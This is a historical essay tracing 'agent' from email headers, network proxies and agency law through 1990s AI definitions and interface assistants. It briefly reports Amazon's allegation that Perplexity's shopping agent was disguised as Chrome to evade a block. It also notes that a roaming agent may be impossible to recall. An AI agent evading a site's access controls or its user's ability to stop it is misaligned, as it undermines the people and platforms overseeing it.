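*Standard for the format of ARPA network text messages* (RFC 733), which David Crocker and three colleagues wrote in 1977, specifies how an email should record who acted for whom. The "From" field names the person who wanted the message sent. The "Sender" field names the "AGENT (person or process)" that sent it, and is required whenever the two differ. A shared login name is not enough for the "Sender" field, which must identify a single responsible agent.

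That agent could be a program. But since programs "cannot be held accountable for their behavior", Crocker and his colleagues strongly recommended that the Sender field of a computer-generated message also name the human responsible for the program.

In one of their office examples, George Jones asks his secretary to send a message, so "From" names Jones, "Sender" names the secretary, and replies go to Jones. If he wants the secretary to handle the replies too, a "Reply-To" field directs them there, and the secretary becomes the "full agent" of the author. In another example, Sam Irving is away on business and has asked Ken Davis to handle his mail. Davis is the author of the message, Davis's secretary sends it, and replies go to Irving. The recipient has to take this arrangement on trust, since no header field proves that Irving asked Davis to handle his mail.

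### Managers, agents and proxies

A *proxy* is a person or program empowered to stand in for another in dealings with third parties. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting may appoint a proxy to vote. Reagle found what appears to be the word's first use about networks in a 1986 paper by Marc Shapiro, who used it for a local object that represents a remote one. Under Shapiro's *proxy principle*, a program that wants to use a service on another machine must first obtain a proxy for that service, and then deals only with the proxy. The program need not know how the proxy communicates with the service. Although the proxy sits next to the program that uses it, it represents the distant service.

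Engineers made "agent" the name of a specific role when they needed to manage large networks remotely. *A Simple Network Management Protocol* (Case, Fedor and colleagues, 1988) describes management stations, from which people monitor and control the network, and management agents, which are programs on the individual devices. An agent performs the functions that the stations request. Case and colleagues kept the agent simple, partly to make it cheaper to develop. A station can only ask it to report or change the value of a variable. To restart a device, for instance, a station might set a variable for the number of seconds until the restart. An agent can also send a short unrequested notice, for example that a link has failed, and the station then determines what to ask about.

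Case and colleagues also built limits into the system. An access policy specifies which variables a group of stations may see and whether the stations may change them or only read them. The policy restricts the stations, which give the orders, whereas a mandate restricts the delegate who receives them.

Case and colleagues use "proxy agent" for an agent that handles requests about a device other than its own. It can translate for equipment such as modems that do not support the protocol, and it can enforce complicated access rules so that simple devices need not. In their example, an operations centre stands between several management stations and the router, mainframe and modem in its region. The stations address the centre using the group names "pub" or "slate", which serve as rudimentary passwords. The centre reaches the devices using the name "secret", which only it uses. Case and colleagues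 also warn that carelessly defined proxies can produce loops.

Warrier and Besaw (1989), in *The Common Management Information Services and Protocol over TCP/IP (CMOT)*, presented a second system, which the internet's governing board intended for the longer term. In this system the manager has the superior role and the agent the subordinate one, although either can start an exchange. In the section on proxy management, Warrier and Besaw write that the term "proxy" originated in the legal community, where it means "an entity empowered to perform actions on behalf of another". Reagle quotes the passage accurately but labels it RFC 1090 instead of RFC 1095.

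Suppose a manager wants the error count from a bridge, a device that joins two local networks, and the bridge understands only its own management protocol. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The manager writes its request in CMIP, the standard management protocol, and sends it to the proxy. The request includes a label that picks out this bridge from the other devices behind the proxy.
2. The proxy translates the request into the terms that the bridge uses.
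3. The proxy sends the translated request to the bridge in the bridge's own protocol.
4. The bridge returns the count to the proxy, and has no contact with the manager.
5. The proxy puts the count into a CMIP reply and sends it to the manager.

The proxy acts as an agent to the manager and as a manager to the bridge. The manager seems to exchange information directly with the bridge, apart from the extra label. Warrier and Besaw would also let a manager request summary statistics from the proxy, or only certain kinds of event from a log. The proxy would have no freedom in this either, because both sides would have the method for calculating the figures in advance.

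This proxy fits the delegate sense much better than the Advice Taker does. The proxy acts for an identifiable party, at that party's request, in dealings with a third party. It needs no intelligence and could operate mostly by looking up entries in a table of translations.

### The user agent

The web inherited both words. In the 1996 specification of HTTP/1.0, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, a proxy makes requests on behalf of other programs, and a *user agent* is the program that initiates a request. Browsers are user agents, and so are the "spiders" that collect pages for search engines. A browser usually fetches a page because someone wants to read it, but a spider may fetch millions of pages unattended, so its "user" is the company that operates it.

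A user agent can identify itself to a website in a line called User-Agent. The site has no simple way to check this line, so it must decide whether to trust it, as with the email header of 1977. Google's Chrome still begins the line with "Mozilla/5.0", a practice that dates from the 1990s, when some sites sent their better pages only to browsers that used the name.

### Agency in common law

The law requires more of an agent than any of these protocols does. The standard summary of American agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which draws on case law and which courts often follow. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes its definition of agency as a "fiduciary relationship" that arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents.

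In the house sale, the owner consents by hiring the estate agent, and the agent consents by taking the job. Control includes the authority the owner keeps. "Fiduciary" refers mainly to loyalty. Within the job, the agent must put the owner's interests before his own, so he may not secretly buy the house through a cousin or accept a payment from a bidder.

An agent's acts bind the principal when they fall within his authority, and sometimes when they exceed it. Suppose a restaurant owner privately tells her manager to spend no more than £500 on wine, but lets suppliers think he handles all the orders. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit and accepts an order for £800 can generally hold her to the order. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. It protects outsiders who rely on what the principal has led them to believe.

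According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, or a principal, because both must be persons, capable of holding rights and owing duties. Programs are instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. Warrier and Besaw could therefore borrow a legal word for their software without giving it the legal status that goes with the word. The commentary's rule concerns who can bear duties and leaves open whether a program can do the work of a human agent.

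### The electronic agent

By then, American law had defined a different kind of agent for electronic trade. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without review or action by an individual. Autonomy here means operating unattended. The program doesn't have to choose or learn anything, so an ordinary online order form can qualify.

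A hardware shop's software might order 200 boxes of screws whenever stock falls below 50, and a wholesaler's software might accept such orders automatically. Under the Act, an order and its acceptance can form a contract even if nobody at either firm knows about them. The order counts as the shop's own act because the shop put the program to work for this purpose, so a court does not have to find that the program itself intended to buy anything.

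That makes a program riskier for its user than a human delegate in one respect. An employee who orders 20,000 boxes may have exceeded his authority, and if the wholesaler had reason to know this, the shop is not bound. A misconfigured program has no authority of its own to exceed, so the shop would have to rely on the general law of mistake to escape the contract.

The Act is more lenient toward a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a program. A customer who types 100 instead of 10, on a site that offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, can undo the order if they report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and have not benefited from them. Businesses therefore have a legal reason to show a confirmation page.

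The commentary to the Act assumes that an electronic agent works only within its preset programming. But its drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and alter their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They regarded such programs as autonomous, not just automatic, in the sense that the programs would not depend on built-in knowledge.

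In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. It again defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review what it does. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an action by the system to the person who used the system to carry it out.

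It also has a rule for unexpected actions by a program. If the wholesaler's program sells a £4,000 machine for 40p, the buyer may not rely on the sale when the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler did not expect it. As with the employee who orders too many screws, an outsider cannot profit from an act that he should have recognised as unauthorised. UNCITRAL reaches this result without treating the program as a legal agent.

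### Agency law as a guide to AI agents

These rules cover who is bound by a program's acts, but not how to keep the program acting as its user wishes. Kolt approaches that problem through two bodies of thought about human agents, the common law of agency and the economic theory of principal-agent problems. The latter studies what can go wrong, and at what cost, when one party delegates work to another.

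His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user sets a goal and a budget but doesn't say which platforms are acceptable or what conduct is forbidden. Kolt raises questions that agency lawyers would recognise as being about a mandate: whether the agent may use any platform that turns a profit, how often it should report back or seek consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who is liable for any harm.

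The economists' theory adds *information asymmetry*, meaning that the agent knows things about the job that the principal does not. An estate agent may know that a better offer is likely next week, or that the photographs are poor. To protect themselves, owners pay a commission, watch what the agent does, and sue or dismiss an agent who cheats them. Kolt argues that such incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. Commissions and the threat of dismissal do not motivate a program, and by the time a person has read the log of its trades, the program may have made thousands more.

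Two things make the limits less severe. The law can put pressure on the company that makes or runs an agent, because the company responds to money and lawsuits even though the program does not. Liability is one of the three principles, along with inclusivity and visibility, on which Kolt would base new technical and legal infrastructure. His approach also does not depend on a program's being an agent in law, because a list of the ways delegation fails can be useful whether or not the delegate is a person.

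### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2026 an American appeals court had to decide who is acting when a program shops for someone. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

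Amazon also sued. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* dates the lawsuit to November as well, but Engadget dates it to March 2026. Perplexity called the case an attempt to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. In March a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that the agent had broken a federal law against computer fraud and temporarily barred it from Amazon.

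To succeed under that law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban because it thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed. According to Engadget, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon. The Indian Express describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

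Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. It also quotes Judge Milan Smith's August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and needlessly hold back a new technology.

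The decision concerned only a temporary ban, and the lawsuit can continue in the lower court, so Amazon may still win. The appeals court's reasoning is close to the older rule that a program is the instrument of whoever uses it. At least in deciding who had accessed Amazon's servers, the Ninth Circuit looked to the person using the program, whereas Harslem and colleagues had wanted the network to recognise the program first and the person afterwards.

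The argument is strongest when a user tells Comet to buy a particular kettle. It would be weaker if the agent had a standing instruction to keep the kitchen stocked and decided when to log in and what to buy. The user would still have set the goal, but would have directed much less of what the agent did on Amazon's servers. Unlike the maker of a kettle or a hammer, Perplexity also supplies the software that makes those choices, and a court could give that more weight as the user's instructions become more general.

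## 1980 to 1996: Autonomy becomes part of the definition

The agents in network management had narrow jobs and almost no choice about how to do them. Some researchers in distributed artificial intelligence wanted several programs to solve one problem together. The individual programs had to make more of the decisions, because none had enough information to direct the rest. By the mid-1990s, many people in the field no longer distinguished agents from autonomous agents. Luck and d'Inverno (1995) objected to this in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* because they considered the difference important.

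### Announcement, bid and award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers, called nodes, working on one problem. No node has enough information to solve it alone, and none is in charge of the whole, so a node with work to hand out must find others that are suitable and free. It does this by putting the work out to tender, as firms do. The node that hands out a task is its *manager*, and the one that carries it out is the *contractor*. These roles apply only within a single contract, so a node can manage one task while it works on another.

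Smith's example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power. Others have computing power but no sensors, and in the "signal task" they look for nodes with sensors to supply them with data.

Node 25 begins by broadcasting an announcement that gives the type of task, the node's position and a deadline of 17:30 GMT on 28 February 1979. The announcement limits bidding to nodes that have a sensor and are in area A, and specifies that a bid should contain the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor.

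Each sensor node receives announcements from several managers and ranks them by distance, because nearby managers are easier to communicate with. It bids just before the deadline set by the nearest manager. In its bid to node 25, node 42 gives its position and lists three sensors, two of type S and one of type T.

Node 25 gives little weight to distance and looks for a combination of bidders with different types of sensor, well spread over its area. It then sends node 42 an award naming the two S sensors the contractor is to use. The manager and the contractor have each applied their own criteria to the match. Smith acknowledged that the basic idea of contracting was not new. In an earlier system he cites, a bid stated only how much spare memory a computer had, whereas his nodes could describe whatever mattered for the task.

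The arrangement has most of the features of the house sale. The manager sets a task and conditions, the contractor reports back, and the manager can end the contract with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts the contractor has awarded. The contractor can choose whether to bid, but bids are binding, so after bidding it has less freedom than an estate agent. A node that wins several awards must queue them. Smith chose this rule because refusals would have required extra messages, though he saw that an urgent task might then wait behind a less important one.

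But the manager in the Contract Net is also a program. People appear only as users, who specify the kinds of task and write the procedures for ranking announcements and bids. The Contract Net therefore shows how programs can delegate to one another, but not on whose behalf the first program acts.

### Agents that do not share goals

The Contract Net protocol relies on nodes to describe their sensors truthfully and to do the work they win. That is reasonable when one team has designed all the nodes for one purpose. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) argued that nearly everyone in distributed artificial intelligence had assumed that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals, and so will share information and carry out whatever others ask of them. It called this the *benevolent agent assumption* and cited the work on the Contract Net as one example. *Negotiation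 as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) had defined distributed problem solving as cooperative.

Rosenschein and Genesereth replied that agents in the real world have their own desires and will not necessarily help each other, but that their conflicts are rarely total. Autonomous land vehicles from two NATO allies might meet with different goals, and even enemies might both gain by avoiding combat for a while. An automated secretary might have to arrange a meeting with another secretary, human or automated, while "properly representing the desires of its owner".

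They used the payoff tables of game theory to work out what such agents should agree to. Two automated secretaries can illustrate their best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma. Each can share its owner's full diary or conceal the free hours the owner would like to keep. The best outcome for each secretary is to conceal while the other shares. The second best is that both share, the third is that both conceal, and the worst is to share while the other conceals. Concealing is better whatever the other does, so both conceal, and both do worse than if they had shared.

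Rosenschein and Genesereth let each agent submit a list of the outcomes it would accept. If an outcome is on both lists, the agents must carry it out. The first secretary can safely list its favourite outcome, in which only the second shares. It leaves out the one in which it alone shares, because it can do at least as well without a deal. It can also leave out mutual concealment, because both secretaries prefer mutual sharing. It knows that the second secretary reasons the same way and so will not accept the first one's favourite. Adding mutual sharing to its list therefore can't make it worse off and may make it better off. The second secretary does the same, so mutual sharing is the only outcome on both lists.

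The proof requires each agent to know that the other is rational in this sense and that the other's offers do not depend on its own. It also assumes that both agents must keep any deal they make, as if something like contract law already applied to the programs. Without that enforcement, each secretary would again do better by concealing.

The automated secretary shows why dropping the benevolence assumption matters for delegates. A secretary that did whatever any other secretary asked would represent its owner poorly, just as an estate agent who tried equally hard to please the buyer would represent the seller poorly. An agent that refuses other agents' requests may look as if it has goals of its own, but it may be refusing out of loyalty to a principal. Rosenschein and Genesereth's payoff tables do not show which is the case, because they include each agent's preferences but not the source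 of those preferences.

### Robots without a central plan

Research on robots gave "autonomous" a more physical meaning. A typical mobile robot of the early 1980s used its sensors to build a model of the room, made a plan from the model and then carried out the plan. From the mid-1980s, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots with no central plan. His *subsumption architecture* divides the control system into layers. Each layer connects sensing to action for one kind of behaviour and can suppress the actions of the layers below it.

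Suppose one layer turns a robot away from large obstacles, a second makes it wander, and a third steers it towards drinks cans. When the third layer detects a can, it overrides the wandering and the robot heads for the can. If somebody steps in the way, the first layer turns the robot aside, and the third steers it back once the way is clear. No part of the robot contains a plan to go round the person, although an onlooker might say that it had planned to.

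Brooks's robot Herbert, which collected empty cans from offices at MIT, worked this way. Franklin and Graesser count each of Herbert's layers as an autonomous agent, because each senses and acts to perform its own task. They describe a software equivalent called Sumpy, which ran in a computer's file system. One of its layers wandered through the directories, others compressed files and made backups, and another put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. The layers hardly communicated, but some could suppress the actions of others. Franklin and Graesser asked whether the wandering layer was autonomous if the compressing layer could stop it, and answered that a person in a lift has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous.

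A robot like Herbert was autonomous in the sense that it ran without an operator steering it. It was much less independent of built-in knowledge, because engineers had designed every layer. It also had no obvious place for a mandate. A person could have told McCarthy's Advice Taker to leave one desk alone by adding a sentence to its premises. A robot made only of fixed layers has no list of premises, so someone would have to change the layers.

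Brooks's robots were also a reason to keep definitions of "agent" broad. *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1994) discusses Shoham's suggestion that researchers often reserved the term for "high-level" systems, which use symbols and may reason explicitly. This condition usefully excludes thermostats, but it also excludes Brooks's robots. Wooldridge and Jennings thought these robots could do things that were "impressive by AI standards", so they rejected the condition.

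### Experience, agenda and motivation

That left them without an easy way to keep trivial devices out. If autonomy means acting without direct intervention or guidance, and rationality means doing as well as possible by some measure, then, as Wooldridge and Jennings noticed, even a transistor is an autonomous rational agent. In 1995 they published a longer survey under the title *Intelligent Agents*, which Wooldridge later used again for his textbook chapter. It distinguishes a weak notion of agency, which they considered relatively uncontentious, from a stronger one. The weak notion has four properties:

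- *Autonomy*: agents work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and at least partly control what they do and what state they are in.
- *Social ability*: they exchange messages with other agents, and sometimes with people, in a language meant for agents.
- *Reactivity*: they perceive their surroundings and respond to changes in good time.
- *Pro-activeness*: they also pursue goals by "taking the initiative".

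The survey adds control to the 1994 definition of autonomy, which covered only the absence of interference. It takes this addition from the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi. The strong notion keeps all four properties and adds that researchers design or describe the agent with concepts they would normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. A strong agent is more humanlike than a weak one, but the definition does not make it more autonomous.

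Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook uses the word differently, calling a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They illustrate this with a clock whose maker knows that the owner will fly to Australia and builds in a mechanism to change the time at the right moment. The clock would behave correctly, but the intelligence would belong to its maker. They also give a practical reason for wanting autonomy: behaviour based on built-in assumptions fails when those assumptions are wrong. For example, a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. They acknowledge that others use "autonomous" for vehicles outside immediate human control, and say that their own sense is stronger.

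By this definition, a program that learns from every correction its user makes is highly autonomous, even if it acts only when the user presses a button, while Herbert has little autonomy.

The textbook's second edition (2003) states the definition in reverse: an agent *lacks* autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts. It also says that a rational agent should learn what it can to make up for incomplete or wrong knowledge. The fourth edition (2020) adds "learning processes" to the percepts. This is a useful fix, because the 2003 wording, read literally, might give some credit for autonomy to a device that merely reacts to what it senses.

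Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. Their autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and affect what it will sense in future. The agenda may come from evolution, as with animals, or from another agent that designed it in, as with software. A program can therefore have its "own" agenda and still pursue only what its programmer wanted.

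Luck and d'Inverno took the question of where goals come from more seriously. They wrote their definitions in Z, a notation based on set theory that programmers use to specify software, and built them up in three stages:

| Entity | Contents | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A set of possible actions and a set of attributes | None |
| Agent | An object with a set of goals | goals ≠ ∅ |
| Autonomous agent | An agent with a set of motivations | motivations ≠ ∅ |

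An *attribute* is any perceivable feature of the world, and a *goal* is a set of attributes that describes a state of affairs to bring about. A *motivation* is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation rather than a goal because it does not describe a particular state of the world, but it may lead an agent to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

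In one of their examples, a cup standing unused on a table is an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it becomes an object again once it serves no purpose. The cup need not know about the goal or have any intelligence. Whether it counts as an agent can also depend on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea in a café clears it away unless he thinks it is storing a customer's tea.

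Agents in this scheme get their goals from other agents, which may have got theirs from others. Luck and d'Inverno need some agents that generate their own goals, because otherwise the chain would have no beginning. Their example is a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may replace this with the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating, it may decide to pause.

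In the formal version, an ordinary agent has a function that takes its goals, what it perceives and the state of the environment, and returns its next actions. This function stays fixed for as long as it remains the same agent. An autonomous agent has a further function that produces the first one from its motivations, so if its motivations change, it may select different actions in the same situation. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that one can regard an autonomous agent as an ordinary agent that is continually replaced by a new one. Unlike Russell and Norvig, who treat autonomy as a matter of degree, they insist that an agent either has it or does not.

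By 1996 the older use of "agent", for the parts of a larger system, had come to involve autonomy. *Programming with Agents* (Travers, 1996), a doctoral thesis supervised by Minsky and examined by Kay, defines an agent as any component of a program that is "designed to be seen as animate". Travers took the general idea from *The Society of Mind*, but he wanted to help beginners write video games and simulate animals. Programmers usually think of a computer as carrying out instructions, and he wanted them to think instead of agents that start actions autonomously to achieve goals. His definition depends on how the designer wants people to see the component, so a very simple mechanism can qualify.

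The table answers the five questions for the main definitions. The strong notion in *Intelligent Agents* would have the same answers as the weak one.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the means? | Who starts the action? | Who can stop it? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligent Agents*, weak notion | Not stated | The agent, at least in part | The agent can take the initiative | Not stated | Not stated |
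| Russell and Norvig, autonomous agent | Whoever decides how to measure success | The agent, drawing on its experience | The agent, in response to percepts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Franklin and Graesser | Evolution or a designer | The agent | The agent, once it is running | The agent, and sometimes a person | Not stated |
| Luck and d'Inverno, agent | Another agent | A robot may choose; a cup cannot | Whoever puts the object to use, or a robot pursuing its goal | Not stated | Not stated |
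| Luck and d'Inverno, autonomous agent | The agent, through its motivations | The agent | The agent | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the definitions covers responsibility, which the 1977 email standard had handled by calling for a human's name. They also barely address how to stop an agent. Franklin and Graesser observe that a person can often stop an agent by pulling the plug, but that one moving between computers over the internet may be impossible to call back. They treat this as a fact about software rather than a fault in the agent.

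### The thermostat as a test

A plain thermostat, with one sensor and one switch, is a convenient test of whether a definition excludes trivial cases. It meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent because it senses and acts, but it has no autonomy in their 1995 sense because it learns nothing. A newer model that records when the householder gets up has a little autonomy.

Under the weak notion of agency in *Intelligent Agents*, the thermostat is reactive and arguably autonomous, since it runs without intervention and has some control over its switch. The autonomy criterion therefore does not exclude it. It lacks social ability, because it has no language for communicating with other agents, and it probably lacks pro-activeness. A manufacturer could give it social ability by connecting it to other devices in the house, but this would not make it better at controlling the heating.

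The same survey offers a better test in its discussion of mental descriptions, where an agent is a system whose "simplest consistent description" requires talk of beliefs and desires. This excludes the thermostat because, as Shoham said of the light switch, a mechanical description is simpler.

Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition covers thermostats and bacteria, writing that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A thermostat meets even their requirement about future sensing, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it will measure later. They are more concerned with excluding payroll programs. A payroll program reads its input and produces payslips, but its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and it runs once and then waits to be called again.

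This distinction doesn't always hold. Many payroll programs keep a running total of the tax each employee has paid and read it back the following month, so their output does affect their later input. A company could also leave the program running continuously and have it check the date. With both features, the payroll program would come close to being an autonomous agent, although it would do the same calculations for the same people. Franklin and Graesser had noticed one of these difficulties in IBM's definition, which required "some degree of independence". They asked whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would qualify.

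For Luck and d'Inverno, a thermostat is an agent because it serves the householder's goal of a warm room, and so is a rock that someone uses to hammer in tent pegs. They would presumably deny that the thermostat is autonomous, because, like the cup, it cannot generate goals, but their formal definition doesn't clearly distinguish it from the robot. The robot's "hunger" consists of maintaining its power level, and it produces the goal of recharging when the level is low. One could equally credit the thermostat with a motivation called "comfort", which consists of maintaining the temperature and produces the goal of heating the room when it gets cold. The Z specification would allow this, because it treats motivations as a basic type with no internal structure and requires only that there be at least one.

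Luck and d'Inverno could answer that the robot, unlike a thermostat, chooses between competing motivations. This difference is real, but their definition does not require such a choice. They also say they have not yet worked out how motivations generate goals, and excluding the thermostat convincingly would probably require that explanation.

### A noise term

Carl Hewitt, whose 1973 paper had described an actor as "an active agent", later remarked that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. *Intelligent Agents* reports the remark and warns that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse, unless researchers discuss the issue.

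The survey also mentions a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. A company that wanted a share of that market had a commercial reason to call its product an agent, and customers had few grounds for objecting under the definitions then in use.

But just before the warning, Wooldridge and Jennings gave the opposite view, that if many people are building interesting and useful applications, "it hardly matters" whether they agree on details of terminology. Russell and Norvig, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quoted, called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and not a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. Such a tool can be useful even if it applies to thermostats, because it helps an engineer ask what any system, including a thermostat, can sense and do and how to measure its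 success. Franklin and Graesser largely agreed, because they held that concepts about the real world always have fuzzy edges, and they expected their own definition to fail there. An online FAQ about software agents declined to give an authoritative definition.

The reply works well enough for engineers who can examine the system, because they lose little if the word is vague. It works less well for someone who has to rely on the word, such as a customer who reads that an "autonomous agent" will handle her email. Depending on the seller's definition, the program might learn from her habits or merely run all night without supervision. In either case, she still doesn't know whether it will stay within her instructions.

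### Definitions with and without a principal

IBM described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations "on behalf of a user or another program" with some independence, using some knowledge of the user's goals or desires. Franklin and Graesser read this as acting for another "with authority granted by the other", which is almost exactly the sense of agent as delegate.

They then set that sense aside. The definitions they had collected seemed to come from two common meanings of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. Anyone who acts in place of another also acts, so the second meaning requires the first, and they decided to define the first. The logic is sound. They also intended to define the broadest class and then add requirements to pick out narrower ones, so they could have brought back the requirement of acting for someone else at that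 stage.

When Franklin and Graesser fitted the earlier definitions into their scheme, they classified the IBM agent as "task-specific". They gave the same label to an agent in KidSim, a programming system from Apple, whose definition requires a specific purpose but no user on whose behalf the agent acts. The words about acting for someone thus disappeared, though nobody had argued against them. The scheme also lists computer viruses as a class of software agents. A virus acts on people's computers without their permission, which shows how far the "actor" sense of agent can extend from delegation.

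The weak notion in *Intelligent Agents* has no principal either, though the survey opens with a digital assistant that looks into travel arrangements for its user without prompting. Pattie Maes and others were building such assistants at the time, and these clearly worked for someone. The four properties do not require an agent to work for its user, or for anyone, and would also fit an assistant that secretly worked for an airline. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, somebody must decide what counts as success, but that person is usually the designer, who may never meet the user.

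Of the writers compared in the table, only Luck and d'Inverno required an agent to act for someone or something else. They noticed that Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted the *Concise Oxford Dictionary* on an agent as one who exerts power or produces an effect, but had left out its second sense, "one who acts for another". Luck and d'Inverno's definition brings back the person served, but it does not require permission. It therefore includes delegates, but also every tool in use. A cup counts as an agent when someone uses it, although it has agreed to nothing and its owner has not authorised it to deal with anybody.

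An autonomous agent again needs no other party and may serve only itself. For Luck and d'Inverno, the chain of borrowed goals begins with such an agent. Yet the factory robot's chief motivation is to fit tyres to cars, which is also what the factory uses it for. The robot's goals come from inside, as the definition requires, but an engineer put the motivation there. By the standard Russell and Norvig apply to the clock, much of the credit for the robot's behaviour should go to that engineer.

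In this scheme, an agent can still be autonomous while acting for someone, because every autonomous agent is also an agent. An estate agent is autonomous because he has his own motives, and one of them, wanting a commission, leads him to adopt the owner's goal of selling the house. Luck and d'Inverno wrote that software agents adopt their users' goals, and that whether they are autonomous depends on how far they can function independently of those users and modify their goals as circumstances change. A user may welcome the independence but find it harder to accept an assistant that modifies its goals, unless it does so in a way the user would have approved.

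## 1984 to 1997: Software assistants and the dispute over trusting them with decisions

Most researchers' definitions of an agent in the mid-1990s left out the person it works for. Designers of software assistants had to consider users because they hoped to sell to them. The designers had to decide what an assistant could do without asking its user first, and they reached quite different answers.

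### The little person in the box

In 1984, Steve Jobs of Apple told *Access Magazine* that computers were still tools that did what people asked, and that the next stage would be computers as "agents". He said it would be as if a little person inside the box had started to anticipate what the user wanted. He expected such computers to mature in the late 1980s or early 1990s. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) quotes the interview.

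Apple presented a similar idea in a 1987 film, *Knowledge Navigator*. According to Willison (2024), Apple made it for a conference speech by its chief executive, John Sculley, and Kay contributed to the concept. It shows a tablet-like computer with an agent called Phil, who talks with his user, does research and manages the calendar. Phil also answers the user's telephone, which makes him a proxy as well as an assistant.

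Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Laboratory, asked for a "digital sister-in-law". A sister-in-law who knows both the films and the person choosing one may give better advice than reviews, and Negroponte wanted a program with both kinds of knowledge. He also wanted to delegate chores, such as looking through thousands of bulletin boards to make sure he missed nothing.

In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) trace the idea of delegating tasks to an interface agent to people such as Negroponte (1970) and Kay (1984). Kay's article therefore reached people who built assistants, whatever its value as history. The paper cites neither McCarthy nor Selfridge. Maes and Kozierok also admit that the techniques of 1993 were still far from producing the humanlike conversations in films such as Apple's.

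### An assistant that learns by watching

Pattie Maes worked on autonomous robots with Brooks and Minsky before she turned to software assistants at the Media Laboratory. Her best-known article about them, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, appeared in July 1994 in a group of papers on agents in *Communications of the ACM*. Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, *Agents*, summarise the two problems she set out to solve as competence and trust. An agent must know when and how to help, and its user must feel comfortable delegating to it.

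She thought the existing kinds of agent did badly on both. Some mail programs let users write rules for sorting messages, but users had to notice that a rule would be useful, express it in an abstract language and change it when their habits changed. Other agents, such as UCEgo, which advised people on the UNIX operating system, came with a large stock of knowledge about a task. These agents took a lot of work to build, and their knowledge then stayed fixed. Users also might not know an agent's limits, because somebody else had programmed it.

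Maes's agents began with very little knowledge and learned from their users, so they were autonomous in the sense that they depended little on knowledge built in by the designer. Maes and Kozierok gave two conditions for this to work. The user's work must be repetitive, so that the agent has something to learn. Its patterns must also differ from one user to the next, because otherwise a designer might do better to build in the common pattern.

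They expected slow learning to help users trust the program. A new human assistant also takes over tasks gradually, while the employer learns how the assistant makes decisions. On this point they agreed with the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman, a critic of agents, who had argued that a program that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start would leave users feeling they had lost control.

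The agent observed what the user did in a program over weeks or months, and stored each situation together with the action the user took. It described an email by features such as the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line, and whether the user had read or answered it. When the user rejected an automated action, the agent could store the right one as a new example. The user could also train the agent deliberately by creating a message with only the sender's name filled in and dragging it to a folder.

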